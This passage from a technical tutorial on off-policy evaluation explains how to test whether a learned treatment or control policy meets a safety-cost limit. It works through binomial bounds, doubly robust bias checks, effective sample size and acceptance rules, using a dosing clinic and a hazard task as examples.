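|---|---|---|
| Count model's prediction is at most 0.10 | 55% | 20% |
| Ensemble mean plus two standard deviations is at most 0.10 | 55% | 5% |
| Exact 95% binomial bound is at most 0.10 | 0% | 0% |

The binomial bound in the last row handles an accident-free log correctly because it depends on the number of visits. If the accident probability is p, the chance of n visits without an accident is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

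p_upper = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 60 this is 0.049, so the cost over 20 steps could be as high as 1 − 0.951^20 ≈ 0.63, and the analyst cannot accept the policy. The 60 visits are equivalent to only three accident-free runs of the target policy, which is little evidence that it has an accident in fewer than one run in ten.

Certifying a cost of 0.10 takes about 569 visits without an accident, or about 900 if the log contains one. With the true accident probability of 0.01, the chance of 569 accident-free visits is only 0.3%. Even a policy with an accident probability of 0.001 per step, whose cost of 0.02 is a fifth of the limit, has only a 57% chance of producing 569 accident-free visits.

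CAP's count-based penalty would also prevent false acceptance here, but it is far more conservative. With two states and two actions, it adds about 3.1 to the 20-step cost after 60 visits, although that cost cannot exceed 1. Reducing the penalty to 0.10 would take nearly 58,000 visits, about 100 times as many as the binomial bound needs. The penalty shrinks in proportion to 1/√n regardless of what the log contains, whereas the binomial bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n when the log has no accidents.

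The binomial calculation needs no importance ratios, because the accident probability depends on the environment, not the policy. It requires that all visits have the same accident probability and that the analyst has identified every dangerous state and action the target policy will reach. In a task with images or many continuous variables, the log may not contain the same state twice, and the analyst then needs a model to decide which records are comparable.

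### What the theory guarantees under partial coverage

A valid upper bound on cost protects against accepting an unsafe policy, however poor the log's coverage is. Suppose that, with high probability, every policy's estimated cost Ĵ_c(π) is within a known margin m(π) of its true cost. Then, with the same probability, every policy with Ĵ_c(π) + m(π) ≤ d is safe. A policy that the log covers poorly has a large margin, so the analyst rejects it.

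Coverage determines whether the analyst can accept a good policy. Since the estimate is at most J_c(π) + m(π), a policy is certain to pass if

J_c(π) + 2 m(π) ≤ d

The log therefore needs to cover one good policy well, which is called partial coverage, and not every policy the analyst might consider.

This is harder to use in learning algorithms, because many of them, including that of Le and colleagues, adjust a penalty according to the estimated cost of each intermediate policy, and the log may cover some of those policies badly. Ko, Tewari and Hong (2025) explain in *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* that guarantees for such methods typically need full coverage. Their algorithm, PDOCRL, avoids estimating the cost of each intermediate policy by learning the policy together with its visiting ratio. It caps this ratio at a chosen value C*, so it cannot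 rely heavily on rare records.

In terms of costs, their theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ the returned policy satisfies

(1 − γ) J_c(π) ≤ (1 − γ) d + ε

and that its reward, on the same scale, is within ε of the best policy that meets the limit. Up to constants and minor factors, ε is C* √(L/n), where n is the number of logged transitions and L grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate policies, ratios and cost functions. The theorem requires that

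- the records are independent draws, and the visiting ratio of an optimal policy is at most C*, which the analyst knows;
- some policy meets the limit with room to spare;
- the candidate ratios include that of an optimal policy;
- the candidate value functions can represent the true reward-to-go of every candidate policy, as well as certain combinations of it with the cost-to-go.

The last condition rules out misspecification. If a clinic considers only cost functions that ignore dose, the condition fails and the theorem gives no guarantee about the policy.

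Even when all the conditions hold, the policy's total cost may exceed the limit by up to ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, the excess could be 0.10, so a policy held to a limit of 0.10 could have a cost of 0.20. For C* = 5 and L = 20, reaching that ε would take about 500 million records, even without the omitted constants. An analyst could set a stricter limit to absorb the excess, but would need to know those constants to choose it.

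Ko and colleagues tested PDOCRL on eight simulated robot tasks, and its average cost was within the limit on all of them. Its average reward was 0.30, compared with 0.52 for a method that imitates the safe episodes in the log, and on two tasks its reward was almost zero. On a drone task, its cost averaged 0.84 of the limit with a standard deviation of 1.01, so some individual results must have been over the limit.

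## Testing the cost model and deciding whether to accept a policy

Disagreement between models is an indirect measure of their error, and its size often does not match the size of the error. Where the log covers the target policy's actions, an analyst can use the doubly robust correction to estimate a cost model's error directly.

### The correction as a measure of bias

DR adds to the model's prediction the average, over the logged episodes, of

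U = Σ_t γ^(t−1) ρ_1:t [ c_t + γ v̂(s_(t+1)) − q̂(s_t, a_t) ]

If the ratios are correct, the log has coverage and the model comes from separate data, the total equals the true cost on average. The average of U is then the true cost minus the model's prediction, or the negative of the model's bias. A positive value means that the model underestimates the cost. Dividing the average of U by its standard error tests the model for bias without requiring more data. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, a protocol for evaluating language models, use the average of U as a check and pass an estimate if the confidence interval around that average contains zero.

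In the dosing example, the dose-blind model predicts 0.038 and the true cost is 0.110, so U averages 0.072. Its standard deviation is 0.68 per record. For a one-sided 5% test that detects a gap 80% of the time, the number of records needed is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.68² / gap²

| Question | Gap | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| Does the dose-blind model predict too little harm? | 0.072 | about 560 |
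| Is the policy's cost of 0.11 above the limit of 0.10? | 0.010 | about 29,000 |

The noise is the same in both rows, but the first gap is about seven times as large, so detecting it takes about a fiftieth of the data. With its 1,000 records, the clinic would very probably learn that its model is wrong but still not know whether the policy meets the limit.

The errors of an exactly correct model average zero under any weights, so a significant departure from zero is evidence against the model even if some ratios are wrong because the analyst misjudged the behaviour policy. The size of the departure is then unreliable. For example, setting the logging probability for the high dose at 0.2 instead of 0.1 changes the average of U from 0.072 to 0.030.

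### Why finding no bias is weak evidence

The test may miss a bias because there are too few data. With 200 records, it misses the dose-blind model's bias in about six logs out of ten. In those logs, a clinic that dropped the correction whenever the test found nothing would report a cost of 0.038 with a very small standard error. It is more useful to check whether the bias could be as large as the gap between the model's prediction and the limit, which is 0.062 here. This requires an upper confidence bound on U, and adding that bound to the prediction gives the DR upper bound again.

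Widely varying weights make the problem worse because they can also make the standard error wrong. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that accurate estimation requires roughly e^L samples, where L is the average logarithm of the cumulative ratio under the target policy. For 20 of the clinic's dosing decisions, that is about 27,000 episodes. This figure is rough because the logarithm typically differs from its average by about 5, which changes the ratio by a factor of e^5, or nearly 150.

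For a rare event, the relevant average is over the target policy's episodes in which the event happens. The theorem also shows that a sample size far below the threshold will probably give an estimate that is too low, as long as the log ratios do not vary too much. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) builds on this result. *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (2025) describes how a sampler can produce many examples of the event with moderate ratios, so that the sample variance looks reassuring even though the sampler badly underestimates the event's probability.

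The hazard example shows how a dangerous model can pass the test. Suppose a model is right about the first ten steps but predicts no accidents after that, so it predicts a cost of 0.096, just within the limit of 0.10, when the true cost is 0.18. The behaviour policy takes the target policy's action half the time, and the log has 10,000 episodes. Over all possible logs, U averages 0.087, which is exactly the amount by which the model underestimates the cost. But that average comes entirely from accidents after step 10 that follow an unbroken run of matching actions, and 92% of logs contain none. In those logs, U contains only noise from the first ten steps.

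### Checking the weights

The usual summary of uneven weights is the effective sample size:

n_eff = ( Σ_i w_i )² / Σ_i w_i²

The effective sample size equals n when all the weights are equal and approaches 1 when one record has nearly all the weight. For the clinic's 1,000 records, it is about 360.

Effective sample sizes are often far smaller in medical logs. Lee et al. (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, evaluated a policy on 500 held-out patients and found an effective sample size of 1.9, even after capping 47% of the per-step ratios. One patient carried two thirds of the total weight. They point out that this figure does not measure the reliability of their main estimator, fitted Q evaluation. It does mean that the weights were of little use for checking that estimator. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading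 as Improvement*, found an effective sample size of about 94 for 44,894 patients from a Korean stroke registry, or 0.21%.

Rhee requires an effective sample size of at least 10% of the records before using importance weights, and Landesberg and Narayan suggest 30%. The clinic's data meet both thresholds but include only about 20 harmed high-dose patients, too few to distinguish 0.11 from 0.10. The effective sample size can be high even when the data completely lack coverage of the high dose. If the clinic had never given that dose, every record would have the same weight of 0.5, and the effective sample size would be 1,000, the maximum.

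Smoothing the weights can also raise the effective sample size without adding any information. Landesberg and Narayan tried to evaluate several language models using responses logged from another model. Smoothing raised the effective sample size from below 1% to more than 80%, but the weighted estimates still ranked pairs of models correctly only 47% of the time, slightly worse than chance. The logging model had rarely produced the kinds of response typical of the others. Landesberg and Narayan also compared the logging model with an identical copy of itself. Every ratio should have been 1, but the effective sample size was 26%, so the recomputed probabilities were unreliable. Any analyst who has to reconstruct the behaviour policy's probabilities should run this check.

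The average weight can reveal problems that the effective sample size misses. It should be close to 1 at every step, but it is 0.5 for the clinic that never gave the high dose. *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) uses both measures, together with confidence intervals, to discard unreliable estimates. All three agree in its example, but they can disagree, as in the clinic's case.

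*Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods* (2016) notes that the expected weight is 1 for any new policy, so the analyst can invent policies just to test the log. If the clinic wrongly believes that doctors gave the high dose to one patient in five, the target policy's average weight is 0.81. For an invented policy that always gives the high dose, the average is 0.5, and the gap from 1 is much easier to notice. Policies that change treatment only for particular groups of patients can expose errors that offset each other in the overall average.

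Over many steps, a low average weight can also mean that the log is too short. Suppose 1,000 patients each receive 20 doses. In about two out of three such logs, nobody receives eight or more high doses, although 87% of patients would under the target policy. The average weight at the last step is then about 0.13, with an apparent standard error of 0.05. The ratios look wrong by 16 standard errors even though they are exact. The analyst can reject the estimate without knowing which explanation is right.

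Poor overlap can make the correction harmful. Yang, Thomas and Li (2026), in *Demystify Doubly-Robust Estimation*, simulated studies of 500 people with a true treatment effect of 1. The table shows root mean squared errors when 40% of people received the treatment and the analyst estimated the weights from a correctly specified model.

| | Good overlap | Poor overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outcome model alone | 0.10 | 0.14 |
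| DR with that model | 0.11 | 0.47 |
| Wrong outcome model alone | 0.40 | 1.09 |
| DR with that model | 0.14 | 2.11 |

The correction fixed the wrong model's estimate when overlap was good but doubled its error when overlap was poor. Dropping people who were almost certain to be treated, or almost certain not to be, cut that doubled error to 0.19, but the simulation assumed the same effect for everyone, so dropping people did not change the right answer. A cost limit covers every patient the policy treats, so a clinic that excludes some patients from the evaluation should keep treating them under its current policy.

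### Checking the errors by region and by step

Cumulative weights discard most of a long log, but an analyst can test the model without them. A correct model's one-step errors average zero for each state and action, regardless of which policy chose the action. In the hazard example, the log of 10,000 episodes contains about 465 accidents between steps 11 and 20. Nearly all have a cumulative weight of zero because some earlier action did not match the target policy's. The model gave these accidents zero probability, so an unweighted comparison of predicted and observed accidents at each step reveals its error.

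The comparison has to be made separately for different actions and regions of the state space. The dose-blind model's unweighted errors cancel exactly over the clinic's whole log, but they average 0.162 among high-dose patients. Detecting this takes about 38 high-dose patients, or a log of about 380 records. Landesberg and Narayan recommend checking errors in ten bands of the predicted score to catch mistakes that offset each other. Weighting the errors within each region shows how much that region's errors matter for the target policy's cost.

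Thomas and Brunskill's partial returns also show how the estimate changes as the correction from logged data covers more steps. The difference between two neighbouring partial returns is the model's weighted average error at one step, so if the model is correct, a plot of the partial returns is roughly flat. Where the line rises, the model is missing harm. For a hazard model that predicts no accidents, the line would keep rising to the last step in a very large log. But with 10,000 episodes, only about nine still have any weight at step 10, and usually none do by step 15. The line then goes flat for lack of data, so the analyst should also plot the number of episodes that still have weight at each step.

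Agreement between different estimators is a weaker check. *Decision Support for Marketplace Policies under Incomplete Evidence* (2026) compares several estimators before recommending a policy for further validation, and treats disagreement as a sign of fragile evidence. But estimators can agree because they share an error. For example, if the log contains no accidents, importance sampling, DR and a model trained on that log all return zero.

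An evaluation can pass other checks and still be misleading because of the outcome measure chosen. In Rhee's stroke study, fitted Q evaluation estimated that a learned policy improved on the doctors' by 0.0101 on the study's outcome scale (p = 0.0002). The result also passed a standard test for unrecorded influences on treatment. Rhee then subtracted the part of each outcome predicted by the patient's condition at admission, and the improvement fell to 0.0025, which was no longer significant.

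For two fixed policies treating the same patients, such a subtraction cannot change the true difference between them. Rhee also retrained the policy and changed other parts of the outcome score, so the fall cannot be attributed to the evaluator's error alone. An analyst can run a cleaner test by keeping the policy fixed, subtracting a function of the starting state from the cost, and adding the function's average back to the estimate. If the estimate changes by more than sampling noise, the cost model fits badly.

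### How much caution to require

Even when every check passes, a point estimate is a poor basis for a decision. With 1,000 records, the clinic's DR estimate has a standard error of 0.0216 and falls below the limit in about 32% of logs, although the true cost is 0.11. A safer rule accepts a policy only if

Ĵ_DR + C × standard error ≤ d

where C sets the degree of caution. The table compares the clinic's policy with a milder one that gives the high dose to 30% of patients and has a true cost of 0.074. It uses a normal approximation and the true standard errors.

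| C | Accepts the policy with cost 0.11 | Accepts the policy with cost 0.074 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | 97% |
| 1 | 7% | 83% |
| 1.645 | 2% | 62% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 48% |

The clinic has to estimate the standard error, and if the log contains unusually few harmed high-dose patients, the estimates of both the cost and its standard error will be too low. At C = 1.645, this raises the false acceptance rate from about 2% to nearly 4%. A strict bound avoids this problem but is too conservative. Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range of possible values, would add 0.19 to the estimate instead of 0.036, so the clinic could accept hardly any policies. Jiang and Li also find strict bounds too pessimistic and use the normal approximation.

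They tested such a rule in Mountain Car, with rewards instead of costs. For each log, they learned four policies, using 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the episodes, and mixed each one with the random behaviour policy in ten proportions, giving 40 candidates. They scored each candidate on the remaining episodes by its estimated value minus C standard errors. The agent adopted the candidate with the highest score, or kept the behaviour policy if no score was above that policy's value.

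DR led to much larger improvements than importance sampling, whose estimates were too noisy for it to accept policies far from the behaviour policy. Both methods did best with C = 0. That result is little evidence about safety, since nearly all the learned policies were good and caution could only delay their adoption. Jiang and Li therefore repeated the experiment with policies trained to get the lowest possible value, and both methods became less safe as C fell. With 5,000 episodes and the same C, DR was at least as safe as importance sampling.

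The second run is more informative for a cost limit, and tests of an acceptance rule should include deliberately bad candidates. The run does not show which C to use elsewhere. Choosing the best of 40 scores makes a false acceptance more likely than it would be for a single policy at the same C. DR also removes far more noise in Mountain Car than it can when accidents are rare.

### From the log to a verdict

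An analyst can put these checks in an order that stops the evaluation before an unreliable estimate can influence anyone:

1. Fix the policy, the limit, the estimator and C, and set aside records that played no part in choosing them.
2. Confirm that the recorded cost measures the harm and that harmful episodes have not dropped out of the log.
3. Compute the average weight at each step, for the target policy and for a few test policies.
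4. Compute the effective sample size, and count the weighted episodes and harmful outcomes behind the estimate.
5. Compute the DR correction, and look at the model's errors by region and by step.
6. Accept the policy if the upper bound is at or below the limit, reject it if the lower bound is above the limit, and otherwise refuse a verdict.

For the clinic, a typical log gives one-sided 95% bounds of about 0.07 and 0.15 on the cost, so the clinic should neither accept nor reject the proposed policy and should keep its current one. It could instead propose giving the high dose to one patient in five. That policy has a true cost of 0.056, and 1,000 new records would almost always be enough to accept it.

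The table applies the same reasoning to other situations. More than one row may apply, and a reason to refuse the policy in any of those rows is enough to refuse it.

| Situation | Estimator | Error to fear | Refuse a verdict when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known ratios, few steps, good coverage, common cost | DR with a separately fitted model | Ordinary sampling error | The limit lies between the two bounds |
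| The same, but with a rare cost | DR, with a bound suited to small counts | A standard error based on too few accidents | A few harmful records decide the result |
| Long episodes, and the state records everything relevant | Double reinforcement learning | A state that omits part of the history | Adding history moves the estimate across the limit |
| Long episodes, and the state may be incomplete | DR or WDR with cumulative ratios | Late accidents that never receive any weight | Average weights drift from 1, or few episodes carry weight at late steps |
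| Estimated ratios, good coverage | DR with cross-fitting and several versions of both models | Errors in both parts that lower the estimate | Reasonable versions fall on both sides of the limit |
| No accidents in the log | Exact binomial bound, if the visits are comparable | A predicted cost of zero | The bound is above the limit |
| Poor coverage | None from the log alone; a model-based upper bound if outside knowledge supports it | Extrapolation from safer actions | Nothing outside the log limits the model's error |
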